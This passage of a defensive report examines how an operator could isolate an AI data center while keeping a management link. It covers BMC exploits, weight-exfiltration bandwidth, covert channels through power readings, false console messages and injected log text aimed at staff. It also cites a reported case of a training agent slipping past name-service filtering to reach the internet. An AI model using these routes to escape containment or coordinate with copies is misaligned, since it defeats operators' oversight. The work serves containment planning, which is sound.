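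Testing would be harder for an AI system than for Moore. It might have no spare server to practise on, and a failed attempt could crash the target BMC, which operators might notice. It also couldn't download firmware once the site was cut off, although it could have saved copies earlier or perhaps read its own BMC's firmware through a host interface. But it may not need to discover a flaw itself, because Moore's talks and scanning tool are public. Network World describes the tool as running the login bypasses automatically. An AI system that had read about a flaw before the isolation would only need to find an unpatched BMC.

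### Which of these attacks have happened

By 2018, criminals were spreading the JungleSec ransomware by getting into servers through their BMCs, according to Moore's timeline. The best-documented implant is iLOBleed, which the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described in 2021. It infected the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controller, apparently from about 2020, and could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

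Attackers have also used a more recent flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, which let them bypass the login over the network and take complete control of the BMC. Eclypsium, which had already reported two batches of AMI flaws, disclosed this one in March 2025 in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. According to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used on 25 June 2025. Moore notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. A listing confirms that somebody used the flaw, but not who, how often or what they did next.

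*Breaking BMC*, which NVIDIA's security team presented in 2023, describes 18 flaws and nine working exploits. The findings matter for AI sites because NVIDIA's AI servers rely on BMCs, but like Moore's chains, they remain laboratory results.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All*, Eclypsium's researchers rented a whole physical server from IBM's commercial cloud, altered the firmware of one of its controllers and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, their change was still there. The test showed that a customer with ordinary access to the host could leave altered firmware on a server that the next customer would use.

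Attackers have used BMCs to enter servers and to hide in them, but the accounts of real attacks don't describe the entire route from a host through its BMC to other BMCs and their hosts. Researchers have shown each step of that route on some equipment. To follow the whole route, an attacker would have to find a site where all the steps work together.

### Firmware that outlasts the cleanup

Malware in the BMC is a particular problem when an operator plans to clean the servers and reconnect the site, because reinstalling the host leaves the BMC untouched. Even a firmware upgrade might not remove it, since the BMC carries out the upgrade and reports its own version, which iLOBleed exploited.

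Signed firmware should prevent this, since the BMC is supposed to reject an image without the manufacturer's digital signature. Moore found ways around this check in several vendors' products. In one case, an attacker with administrator rights could plant a program through the BMC's backup-and-restore function, which did not require a signature on the saved settings. The program would run each time the BMC started and survive a reset, without any change to the firmware. Moore rated the flaw only medium severity, presumably because it needs administrator rights. On an isolated site, an untrusted host may already have those rights through the host interface.

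An operator who suspects tampering may therefore have to read the BMC's flash chip directly or replace the board. At five minutes per server, inspecting 12,500 chips would take more than 1,000 person-hours, and it would probably take longer if technicians have to open the cases. Checking only a sample could easily miss a handful of altered controllers.

### Fixes so far

Fixes were still arriving product by product in late 2026. Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC on 15 September. Eight days later, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) analysed an already-known Lenovo flaw that gives an attacker full control of the BMC's operating system. As of late October, runZero was still promising in its general notice to release technical details as talks with vendors concluded, and it advised owners to watch for their vendors' advisories.

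Other BMC flaws from 2026 came from outside Moore's project. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* describes a fix for an OpenBMC flaw that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* lists five flaws in Cisco's controllers, one of which could let an attacker without a login change any user's password, including an administrator's.

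Some of these problems will never be patched. The IPMI password weakness is part of the specification. HPE has released its last firmware version for iLO 4, and 269 of the 694 controllers that Moore found using factory passwords were already running that version, so up-to-date firmware had not protected them.

An operator may hesitate to update thousands of BMCs during an isolation, since a failed update could disable the controllers that staff need. With the links cut, staff would also need another way to bring updates into the building. For planning purposes, the BMCs will still have whatever flaws they had when the isolation began.

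### Why an AI site might be harder to attack

The route from the host requires administrator rights on the host, which most AI workloads don't have. Cloud operators usually run programs inside containers or virtual machines, which are meant to isolate them from the underlying operating system. Software in a container would have to break out before it could use the host interfaces in the table above. An AI agent whose developers gave it full rights on a machine to do its work doesn't face this obstacle, and neither does a customer who rents a whole server. Some companies that rent out whole servers disable the IPMI host interface for this reason, according to Moore.

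Large cloud operators also design much of their own hardware, which Moore's two samples may not represent. They can omit IPMI, add a separate security chip or leave out the host interface. But they don't always write the firmware from scratch. Network World lists Google and other very large operators among OpenBMC's users, and a flaw in shared code can affect every product that includes it. Whether a particular flaw affects a company's servers depends on which parts of OpenBMC the company uses, and companies seldom publish that.

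Segmentation is the best reason for confidence because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw. An operator with 12,500 servers who relies on locking the host interfaces has to get the setting right on every one. If 1% are wrong, 125 hosts can control their BMCs. Blocking traffic between BMCs requires correct settings on about 261 48-port management switches, and it works even if every host controls its own BMC. Those BMCs can still attack the management gateway, which has to accept some traffic from them. A mistake on one switch would also connect up to 48 BMCs to each other, but an attacker would gain much less from that than from reaching the whole site.

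## Can a kept management link carry data or commands across the isolation?

A management link that stays up carries commands by design, and a fast one could also carry a stolen AI model out of the building. When every production link is down, software on the site can reach the outside world only through the management link or a line the operator forgot.

Bulk data could leave over the link. The most important example is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run a copy. A short instruction could pass in either direction, for example between an AI system on the site and a copy of it elsewhere. An outsider could also get in from the operator's side by taking over a laptop, an account or the management gateway. These three cases require very different amounts of link capacity and access.

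| Crossing | Capacity needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk data going out | Megabits per second for hours or days | Software on the site that can read the data and put it on the link, and a machine outside to collect it |
| A short instruction going in or out | A few hundred bytes | Some traffic on the link that one end can write and the other can read |
| An outsider entering | Enough for an ordinary login session | An operator's login, or a flaw in the gateway or another device with an outside line |

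### How long a terabyte takes

A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte. Many serial consoles run at 115,200 baud, or 115,200 bits per second. The line normally sends ten bits for every eight-bit byte, because it marks where each byte starts and stops, so it carries 11,520 bytes per second:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 11,520 ≈ 86.8 million seconds, or about 2.75 years.

The table compares this with faster paths. It assumes that each one runs at full speed without interruption.

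| Path out of the site | Bytes per second | Time for 1 terabyte | Amount sent in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serial line | 11,520 | 2.75 years | 5 gigabytes |
| 1,000 serial lines together | 11.5 million | About a day | 5 terabytes |
| Cellular link at 50 megabits per second | 6.25 million | 44 hours | 2.7 terabytes |
| Private line at 1 gigabit per second | 125 million | 2.2 hours | 54 terabytes |

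One serial line is nearly useless for stealing a large model, but a data center has many of them. In *Mind the Gap*, a talk about gaps in network separation, Moore (2026) describes console servers with 32 or 48 lines as common. Twenty-one 48-line servers would supply the thousand lines in the table. Each of the 12,500 servers in the earlier example could also send console text through its BMC. Together they would produce 144 million bytes per second, more than the gigabit line can carry. Slow consoles therefore don't protect a site that has thousands of them, because the limit is the management link they share. The thousand lines would need a link of at least 92 megabits per second to finish in a day, so over the cellular link they would take 44 hours.

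Actual transfers would probably be slower because cellular services usually upload more slowly than they download. At 10 megabits per second, the terabyte would take more than nine days. But many useful models are smaller. A model with 100 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, fills 50 gigabytes. Sending it would take 50 days over one serial line or 2.2 hours over the 50-megabit link.

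A two-day transfer should be noticeable on a link that carries little besides typed commands, but it is harder to notice if the link also carries logs. An operator who is containing an AI system wants the system's logs, and Rogers' staff lacked logs they badly needed in 2022. If each of the 12,500 servers sends 1,000 bytes of log text per second, the site sends 1.08 terabytes a day, slightly more than the whole model. A terabyte spread over a week would add only about 13% to that traffic. The hosts also write many of these logs, so software that controls a host can choose what its logs contain.

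A private management link ends at the operator's own equipment, so a model sent over it would arrive on a company laptop or log server, and a thief would still have to collect it from there. Bulk theft over such a link therefore requires access to systems on the operator's side as well as at the site. If the link runs over the internet, a badly configured gateway might let the data reach an outsider directly.

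### A 300-byte message

An instruction to delete some files, start a program or contact a particular address fits easily into 300 bytes, about the length of two text messages. One serial line can carry 300 bytes in 26 milliseconds.

Slowing the link down would not prevent this. If an operator limited it so severely that the terabyte would take 100 years to leave, the link would still carry about 317 bytes per second, enough for one 300-byte message every second. Any link fast enough for typing commands could carry a message of this size, so slowing the link limits the theft of weights but does very little against coordination.

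It does little to protect small secrets either. An encryption key may be 32 bytes long. One serial line could carry ten megabytes of source code in less than 15 minutes, and that code might contain much of what a competitor would want to know about a training method.

However, coordination also requires the recipient to know where to look for the message and how to read it. An outgoing message that gets through may still achieve nothing if the AI system has no copy or accomplice outside. An incoming message needs software waiting for it on the site. An operator who knows that the same AI system runs at several sites should worry more about short messages than one who is isolating the only copy.

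The link can also carry messages to the operator's staff, because consoles show them output from the host. Software that controls the host can print a false fault report there, perhaps leading a tired engineer to reconnect a cable. If the operator uses an AI tool to read the logs, text from the isolated site could affect that tool too, because language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they process. Nobody has published a case of either at an isolated AI site, but either would take only a few lines of text.

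### Entering through the operator's side

An intruder who gets in as an operator doesn't need a covert channel, because the management network will execute the intruder's commands as if they were legitimate. This happened in February 2022 at Viasat, an American satellite company whose KA-SAT network supplies broadband in Europe.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the attacker exploited a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff into a private network from outside. This gave the attacker remote access to the network's "trusted management segment". The attacker then moved to the part that staff used to operate the network and sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

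Viasat's staff were already dealing with another attack. Just after 03:00 UTC on 24 February, modems in Ukraine had begun flooding the network with traffic, and others started as staff forced the first ones offline. At about 04:15, modems across much of Europe began dropping off the network, and tens of thousands went offline over roughly 45 minutes. A factory reset could repair them, but sending a new modem was often quicker, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors.

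Viasat believes the purpose was to interrupt service, and it found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' data. The attack therefore involved sending commands in rather than taking data out. Sending the same short command to many devices takes little capacity, so a low-capacity management link would probably not have prevented it.

The public evidence for these details is weaker than it looks. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* notes that Viasat's account is not a complete forensic report and leaves out the logs. Aerospace America lists three sources that agree the attackers got in through the VPN appliance: Viasat itself, a Johns Hopkins University study and the security researcher Ruben Santamarta. But the Johns Hopkins study used open sources, and Santamarta examined one of the modems, which would be unlikely to show how someone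 entered the management network. Their agreement with Viasat may rest largely on Viasat's own statement.

Home modems are fairly similar to BMCs. Both are small computers that accept remote commands from a trusted network, including commands that can disable them, and an operator manages thousands of nearly identical ones. The UK, the EU and the US attributed the Viasat attack to Russia, and a state could also target a company with a very valuable AI model.

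The operator's side of a management link may also include other companies. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, was running the affected part of KA-SAT for Viasat. The government and mobility users whom Viasat managed directly were unaffected. Viasat doesn't blame Skylogic for the misconfiguration, but an operator that checks only its own employees' access could miss a maintenance contractor with a working login.

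The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose that 50 people can log in over the management link, and that each has a 1% chance of having an intruder on their laptop during the isolation. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one laptop has an intruder is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

With five people it would be about 5%. A hardware key at login gives only limited protection, because an intruder who controls the laptop can wait for its owner to log in and then use the open session.

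An AI company's engineers may use the company's own models to write and run commands on their laptops. If the operator is trying to contain one of those models, it may be working at both ends of the management link. Cutting the site's production links does not stop the copy on the laptop from sending commands wherever the engineer's account allows.

### Infected servers on the management network

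At CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, the attackers probably started from the servers. In August 2023, the company was moving machines from one data center to another. According to a translation of its notice published by LowEndBox, some of the machines carried an infection that CloudNordic did not know about and that had not been active in the old data center. During the move, staff connected servers from previously separate networks to the internal network that managed all the company's servers.

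SecurityWeek reported that the attackers used that network to reach the central administration and backup systems. They then encrypted the disks of every server, along with the primary and secondary backups. CloudNordic and its sister company Azero could not recover the data, and most of their customers lost everything stored there, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack*.

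CloudNordic called this explanation its best estimate, so the attackers' route is less certain than the damage. ITPro's *‘Worst case scenario’ ransomware attack cripples Danish cloud provider* reported that the company also saw no evidence that the attackers had copied customers' data out. That finding calls for some caution, because the attack may also have destroyed the logs that would have shown copying. Either way, the attackers could destroy the data without moving it out of the building, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not have saved it.

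Staff could repeat CloudNordic's mistake while isolating an AI site. A technician hurrying to restore access to BMCs on shared ports might connect the production switches to the management network. Every untrusted host on those switches could then reach the management network without going through its own BMC.

### Files over a serial console

The clearest case of intruders using a management channel to hide traffic comes from office computers. In 2017, Microsoft reported that a group it calls PLATINUM had been moving files through Serial over LAN, a text console in Active Management Technology, Intel's remote-management system for business computers. Like a BMC, this system runs on a small separate processor.

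This separate processor has its own network software. Its traffic bypasses the operating system, so a firewall or monitoring program running in that system could not detect or block it. The console kept working even after someone disabled networking in the operating system, as long as the cable was still connected. An operator who isolates a server by changing its software settings could therefore leave this kind of channel open.

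PLATINUM needed administrator rights on the computers and a username and password for the management function, but not a flaw in Intel's technology. Microsoft didn't know whether the group had switched on the function or found it already running. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a handful of computers, in organisations in Southeast Asia whose networks the group had already broken into.

The report is good evidence that intruders can use a text console to transfer files. It is weaker evidence that they can do so across an isolation, because the group used the channel within networks it had already entered. The files also travelled over an ordinary network cable, so equipment elsewhere on the network could in principle have observed the traffic. At an isolated data center, the management gateway could observe it, but would have to distinguish a file transfer from an engineer reading a long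 log. Microsoft gave no transfer speed, so the case can't be used to check the estimate for a terabyte.

### Management ports on the public internet

Management networks are often less private than their owners intend. On 6 May 2026, the security company Lava searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for BMCs that answered IPMI requests. It found 36,872, according to Help Net Security, and 24,650 of them returned data calculated from a password without requiring a login. More than 14,000 of the 36,872 were in the United States, The Hacker News reported.

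The total is plausible because it is close to the 40,634 in Moore's scan, though decoys inflate his count and may inflate Lava's. Lava also found a ransom note on the login page of one HPE controller. Nobody has confirmed whether the attacker encrypted that server's data, but the note shows that someone had enough access to change the page. According to Techzine, the researchers did not claim this proved large-scale exploitation.

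As BTW Media points out, Lava counted addresses, which cannot show how many data centers or operators are behind them. Getting a response to a login request also does not amount to a break-in. For 6,240 of the controllers, the response for a blank username matched a weak password, and for another 2,340, the response for a named account matched a password on a public list. Lava recovered the passwords of two servers at a GPU rental company but did not log in to them.

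None of this measures the performance of well-run AI sites. An internet scan finds only controllers that respond over the internet, so a site with 12,500 BMCs on a private network adds nothing to the count. Lava also had no figure for the number of BMCs in the world, so nobody can turn 36,872 into a failure rate. The scan does show that many owners have not followed long-standing advice against exposing BMCs to the internet. Supermicro, which made more than half of the controllers that responded, already gives its customers this advice. The GPU rental company's servers show that newer AI hardware can be exposed too.

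Isolating a site by cutting its production internet connection also removes the exposure of a BMC reachable through that connection, but a BMC reachable through the management side stays exposed. The operator may have kept that side open on purpose.

Cellular equipment is a likely source of this problem. Moore notes that console servers commonly have cellular backup links. Cellular gateways connect to a site's internal network while offering their own management page at an address assigned by the phone company. Some equipment also opens a support connection to its supplier and keeps it open. Moore observes that neither kind of connection appears in the site's firewall rules. One login to a console server gives almost the same control as physical access to every device connected to it, possibly a whole cabinet, so one forgotten modem could matter more than thousands of properly hidden BMCs.

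### Services that the operator allows

Isolation can also fail through a service the operator deliberately permits. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past the filtering on its name service and reached a public chatbot, although the company's safety case had assumed no live internet access.

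OpenAI resumed the training on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the internet and communicate across isolation boundaries. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no route to the internet that the agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

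These were restricted research environments rather than sites with their production links cut, and the public reports do not mention a management link being involved. OpenAI's tests still give reason to doubt that an AI system would use only the routes its operator had thought of. A single management link may carry several services, including name lookup, clock updates and log collection, so the operator has to check what each service can reach outside the site, including any server that forwards requests to another.

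## Which restrictions make the link safer, and what do they cost the operator?

Most restrictions that make a management link safer also remove something operators use for repairs. Blocking traffic between BMCs is probably the best tradeoff, because it keeps one compromised server from being used to reach thousands of others and seldom interferes with repairs. Limiting the link to power commands or outgoing readings hampers operators much more, because remote staff can then stop a server or monitor it but can't fix it.

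### Official advice since 2013

The US government has warned about these controllers for over a decade. In a 2013 alert, *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, CISA said that attackers could use IPMI to gain nearly the same control as someone standing at the server. In June 2023, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published an information sheet, *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*. Its main advice, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, is to change default passwords, put BMCs on their own VLAN, limit which machines may contact them, and check for firmware updates every month or quarter. The sheet also covers unused BMCs, because someone may connect one by accident.

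Nothing seems to have replaced the 2023 sheet, which NSA still listed in its public library in July 2026, but later advice goes further. The December 2024 guidance for telecoms companies recommends a physically separate management network and blocking traffic between managed devices. Moore ended his August 2026 talk with a ranked list of controls, with turning off IPMI first and turning off the host interface second. Industrial Cyber's long summary of the 2023 sheet doesn't mention the host interface. That omission matters at an isolated AI site, where the operator may distrust the host more than it distrusts anyone on the network.

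### Closing the host interface

Turning off the host interface closes the most direct route from untrusted software to the server's BMC. An operator can do this by setting the BMC to refuse commands from the host or by blocking the drivers in the host's operating system. Moore recommends both, but software with administrator rights can usually load the drivers again, so only the BMC setting is much use against an AI system that controls its host.

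Some operators want to keep part of the connection between a host and its BMC. Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, learned from a supplier that BMC software in its fleet had critical flaws, including the ASPEED bridges that give a host access to its BMC's memory. Chamorro and Weekly report in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that only some of the company's firmware versions were vulnerable. Cloudflare tested and installed a patch. It also limits which programs on a host may contact the BMC, but keeps the connection for firmware updates and monitoring. Such a limit stops ordinary programs, but if the host's operating system enforces it, an intruder with administrator rights could remove it.

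A filter on the BMC is safer, because it can let the host read temperatures but block it from adding accounts or replacing firmware. Allen, Jacobsen, Roman and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack*, proposed a similar rule for the supercomputers at US national laboratories. The host would have read-only access or no access to firmware and its settings, and administrators would make all changes through the BMC.

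Closing or filtering the interface does not disable the ASPEED bridges, which have their own firmware settings. The bus that connects the BMC to GPUs and power supplies also stays open, since the BMC uses it to read their sensors. Resetting a lost BMC password is the repair most affected. An administrator can normally do this from the host in seconds, but with the interface closed, a technician may have to go to the machine.

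### Reserved ports without failover

A reserved port with failover switched off keeps the BMC off the production network, whereas a shared port can connect it by accident. Network World describes how a BMC may lose its settings through a reset or checksum error and then request an address from whatever network it is cabled to. A reserved port does not restrict the host interface, and without failover, a broken cable leaves the BMC unreachable until someone replaces the cable.

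The cost of the extra cabling depends on the rack's design. Oxide, an American company that sells complete racks of servers, at first insisted on shared ports, partly to avoid doubling the number of cables. *The Network Behind the Network* (2023), an episode of the company's podcast Oxide and Friends, explains that this reason disappeared when Oxide built the cables into the back of the rack, where servers connect without anyone plugging in a cable. An operator with existing racks can't do this and has to pay for the cables and switches.

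### Blocking traffic between BMCs

Oxide's rack is also designed to stop one controller from attacking another. Oxide's *Management Network Topology and Proprioception*, a design document, specifies a separate VLAN for each controller on the rack's management switch. The switch forwards a controller's messages, including broadcasts, only to the management gateway. It also drops any packet that arrives with a VLAN tag, so a controller can't reach another by forging a tag. Oxide wanted this partly to make it harder for an exploit to spread.

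Moore also recommends a VLAN for each device where the network allows it. A standard VLAN label allows only 4,094 numbers, so a large site, like the earlier example with 12,500 servers, can run out. Oxide needs only 39 in each rack and can reuse them in the next. Many switches have a simpler setting, usually called port isolation, that lets each port send traffic only towards the gateway.

Neither of these is on by default. In one Dell guide, the management switch has all its ports on a single VLAN by default, and the rack's power strips are connected to the same switch as the BMCs. In that setup, a compromised BMC could try to log in to the power strips and other BMCs.

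The operator can set each BMC to accept connections only from the management servers, as Supermicro's *Best Practices BMC Security* (2022) advises. This helps if a switch is misconfigured, but it relies on the BMC's own software and on 12,500 correct settings.

Turning off IPMI removes the password weakness in its specification, and Network World advises blocking it on the network too, not just in each BMC's settings. Staff then lose any scripts that use IPMI, and remote control of servers too old for Redfish. Redfish also has flaws. Moore found one that attackers can exploit without logging in, and attackers could also use Redfish to reach the MegaRAC flaws that Eclypsium found.

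When the switch blocks traffic between BMCs, a compromised BMC can still attack the gateway. The restriction mainly inconveniences people in the building, because a technician who plugs a laptop into an ordinary port will reach the gateway but none of the BMCs. A site that wants staff to work directly from the switch during full isolation needs a few ports with wider access, in a locked cabinet.

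### Checking the firmware with a separate chip

Signed firmware should keep altered software off the BMC, because a digital signature shows who produced an image. A checksum detects only accidental damage, since an attacker can calculate a new one for an altered image. Moore found a vendor whose update process seemed to check only a checksum. The BMC performs the signature check itself, so an attacker who already controls the BMC can make it skip the check.

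A separate chip, called a root of trust, can examine the BMC's firmware without relying on the BMC. *A disappearing Service Processor* (Abbott, 2025) describes Oxide's version. When the rack's controllers start up, the chip calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the firmware in each controller's flash memory. Higher-level software can then compare the hash with the expected one. That comparison would have exposed malware like iLOBleed, which hid by faking a firmware upgrade.

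An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running controller may change only its working memory, so the firmware in flash still matches its hash. Genuine firmware with a known flaw also passes the check. Rollback protection helps with old versions because the device stores a version number and refuses any image with a lower or equal one (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Part II*). Petrie and Aarne also warn that disturbing the chip's voltage at exactly the right moment can make a false signature pass on devices without protection against this. That attack normally requires equipment at the circuit board, so it is more of a concern with insiders than with software on the host.

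According to the 2023 sheet, many servers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, but its presence doesn't guarantee that anything checks the BMC. Buyers should ask what the chip checks.

Firmware checks make a bad update harder to repair because rollback protection prevents staff from reinstalling the previous version, which is the usual fix. If the chip blocks startup whenever a firmware hash doesn't match the list of expected hashes, an out-of-date list could disable working controllers. A fully isolated site needs its own copy of that list and software to compare the hashes.

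### Replacing the controller

Staff who distrust a BMC can also replace it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares server designs, has a specification called DC-SCM (Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module), which moves the BMC and its security chip from the motherboard to a plug-in module. A technician can then install a clean module and keep the rest of the server.

The module makes a small cleanup practical. If the operator suspects 1% of the 12,500 BMCs, the site needs 125 spares, and replacing them takes about 21 person-hours at an assumed ten minutes each. If the operator suspects all of them, the site needs 12,500 spares, which it is unlikely to have. Before replacing a module, staff also have to clean the host and close the host interface, or the host may infect the new module in the same way as the old one.

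Petrie and Aarne suggest that a replacement management controller on an AI processor could also hold a device that checks how a company uses its chips. They propose this as a way to verify promises about AI development, and nobody has shown that it would help an operator contain a system.

### A smaller controller

Oxide replaced the ordinary BMC with a simpler chip that it calls a service processor. Oxide's Bryan Cantrill complains that a BMC is a second computer inside the first, often running a very old version of Linux. The service processor handles temperature and other sensors, power and the serial console, "and that is about it", according to Cantrill. It isn't a system that several users can log in to. An attacker therefore has fewer programs to exploit, though the chip can still switch off the host.

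The smaller controller makes recovery slower. To restore a server that can't start normally, staff send a disk image over the management network, and the service processor feeds it to the main processor through a serial line. The podcast's notes suggest the upload takes hours. An ordinary BMC would instead present the image as a USB drive.

A simple controller can also fail. Abbott describes a service processor in a new server model that kept disappearing from the management network while its host was still running. To diagnose it, engineers had to attach a probe to connectors that Oxide doesn't expect anyone to use in a working rack. They traced the fault to the way the chip handled one region of memory, and it hasn't recurred since they fixed it. At an isolated site, such a fault would leave operators unable to stop a running host through its controller.

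Oxide's *Rack Components* describes another way to stop it, using a separate controller to turn off each of the rectifiers that convert the rack's power supply. This controller also receives its commands over the management network, so this method doesn't work if that network is down.

The rest of the design isn't ideal for isolation with a management link. Oxide's *Networking* explains that management traffic never leaves the rack, and that the gateway runs on one of the rack's servers and reaches the controllers through the production switch. Remote staff presumably send commands over the production network, so cutting that network would leave them with only the rack's technician ports. Software that took over the gateway's server could also send commands to every controller in the rack. Customers' programs run in virtual machines, which should make such a takeover harder, but a company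 that gives an AI system full control of its servers loses this protection.

These are Oxide's accounts of its own product, which is for general computing rather than training large AI models. They show that a company can sell servers without a conventional BMC. An AI company would need to persuade its suppliers to do the same.

### Controlling the people who log in

A management gateway keeps laptops from connecting directly to BMCs. Cloudflare's staff connect through gateways that the company calls jump hosts, and log in through its own access service, Cloudflare One. An operator who copies this arrangement should check that the access service still works when the site is cut off.

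A gateway can also record sessions, including each command and whatever appears on the screen. Recordings help investigators and may deter a dishonest employee, but they don't stop a harmful command unless somebody is watching live. Recording rarely makes a repair harder, but recordings that contain passwords need protection too.

Cloudflare records logins, power changes and firmware changes on its BMCs, and reported no malicious activity after it learned of the flaws. That finding is less reassuring about the ASPEED bridges than about other flaws, because a host can use the bridges without logging in. An intruder on a BMC might also alter its logs, so the operator should copy log entries to another machine as they are written.

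Two-person approval makes the gateway wait until a second person agrees to a command. This closes the route through a single stolen laptop. In the earlier example of 50 people, each with a 1% chance of an intruder on their laptop, needing two compromised laptops instead of one lowers the risk from 39% to

1 − 0.99^50 − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

With five people it is about 0.1%. These figures assume that the laptops are compromised independently. If everyone uses the same AI assistant to write commands, and that assistant is the system they are trying to contain, two laptops may be little safer than one. A tired colleague may also approve a command without understanding it.

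Requiring a second person's approval makes the operator wait, which is worst when a system is doing harm and the second person is asleep. One compromise is to require two people for consoles, firmware and anything that reconnects the site, but let one person switch servers off. Someone with a single stolen login could then shut down the site but couldn't open a console or reconnect anything.

Short-lived access gives an engineer a login for particular servers that expires after, for example, an hour. This stops an intruder from getting in with an old contractor account or a password stolen last month. An intruder who already has access to the engineer's laptop can still use the login until it expires. Long repairs also become awkward, since the login might expire before a large disk image finishes uploading over a slow link.

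### Why "power commands only" still depends on software

An operator might keep the management link but allow only power commands. The cable could still carry other traffic, so only software on the BMC, the gateway or both enforces the restriction.

A BMC restricts access through accounts with limited rights, but the available levels are too broad for this purpose. In the firmware that Moore read, the level that allows switching a host on usually also allows choosing what it starts from and clearing the event log. The serial console usually needs even fewer rights. On Huawei's controllers, the same account could also switch the BMC between its reserved and shared ports. A "power only" account may therefore let an intruder restart a server from a different disk and erase the event log.

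Some attacks don't need an account, so the limits an operator sets on accounts don't stop them. NVIDIA's security team found a flaw in AMI's firmware that an attacker could exploit during a login attempt, before the BMC had accepted a password. Anyone who could send such an attempt could run their own code on the BMC. NVIDIA reported the flaw to AMI so that AMI could release a fix.

The gateway can enforce a tighter limit by writing its own requests to the BMC instead of forwarding the operator's messages. It could accept only a server number and a word such as "off" or "status", and send back one of a few fixed replies. An outsider couldn't use it to send a malformed login to a BMC, and text from the host couldn't reach the operator's screen. But the gateway would need a password for every BMC, so an intruder who took it over could send any command. Even if the gateway is secure, a BMC that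 has been tampered with could ignore requests or return false reports.

Leaving out the "on" command as well would remove more risk, since a host may load altered software when it starts. Staff in the building would then have to restart servers by hand. With or without it, remote staff couldn't read an error message or reinstall an operating system.

### Links that carry light in one direction

A one-way link enforces its restriction in hardware. An ordinary fibre connection has a light source and a detector at each end, so both sides can send. A one-way link has only a light source inside the site, one fibre, and a detector outside. Even an intruder who controls every computer outside can't send a command back along it, because the outside end has no light source and the site's end has no detector.

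A link that only carries data out of the site prevents the outside computer from confirming that data arrived, which most network programs rely on. A collector inside the site therefore gathers readings and sends them without waiting for a reply, and a second computer outside receives them and passes them on. The outside computer can't request a lost reading again, so the collector can send important data twice. For temperatures, the operator can wait for the next reading.

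Allen and colleagues use "one-way" in a weaker sense, since their BMC would still both send and receive on the management network. They propose that the BMC deliver the operating system and secret keys to its host through shared storage, so that a user on the host can't fetch other machines' keys over the network. Their plan assumes that the host can't take over its BMC, which Moore has shown to be a risky assumption. In 2020 they knew of no provisioning tool that implemented all their ideas.

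Data can still leak out over a real one-way link. An AI system can raise or lower a server's power use by changing its workload, so each power reading could carry one bit of a message. If the operator reads the power use of 12,500 servers every minute, a 300-byte message (2,400 bits) would fit in one minute's readings from 2,400 of them. To decode the message, someone outside would need access to the readings and knowledge of the code. Sending out a 50-gigabyte model would take about 61 years, even using all 12,500 servers at one bit per server per minute.

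Software that took over the collector could send data much faster because it could fill the whole link. The operator can limit this by choosing a slow transmitter. At four bytes per server per minute, the readings total 833 bytes per second, which fits on a 9,600-bit-per-second serial line. That line carries at most 960 bytes per second, so sending the 50-gigabyte model would take about 20 months. In five days, though, the line could carry about 415 megabytes, enough for a great deal of source code.

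The link is most useful when there are also staff in the building, because staff elsewhere can see a fault but can't act on it. Remote staff also can't fully trust readings from the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Readings from separate power meters on the racks would be harder for software on a server to falsify.

### Five ways to keep some control

The table compares five options, assuming every production link is down. Its entries follow from how each option works, since nobody has published a comparison of them at an AI data center.

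| Option | What staff elsewhere can do | What could cross the isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Full remote console | Almost any repair that doesn't involve touching the hardware | Bulk data, short messages and an intruder's commands |
| Power commands only | Switch servers on or off and ask for their state | Short messages hidden in the servers' states; an intruder's power commands; much more if the BMC or gateway software has a flaw |
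| Outgoing readings only | Watch temperatures, power use and faults | Outgoing messages, and data up to the link's capacity; no commands |
| Link unplugged until staff connect it | Nothing until someone in the building plugs it in | Nothing while unplugged; afterwards, whatever the link normally allows |
| Remotely operated breaker independent of the BMCs | Cut power to a group of racks | A command to open or close the breaker, and a report of its position; more if the breaker's controller has a flaw and a connection to other equipment |

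Unplugging the link is the cheapest option and needs no special equipment. How much protection it gives depends on how long staff leave the link connected each time they plug it back in. At 50 megabits per second, ten minutes a day can carry 3.75 gigabytes, so a 50-gigabyte model would take two weeks to copy out, but a short message could leave in the first second. Keeping the link unplugged also slows every remote repair, because someone has to reach the cabinet and confirm that the request to connect is genuine.

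Similarly, nobody can use Oxide's technician ports until a person connects a cable. According to Oxide's *Network Preparations*, a connected administrator can configure and update the rack, and Oxide's engineers can open a support shell. A site that relies on ports like these should therefore also restrict who can log in once the cable is connected.

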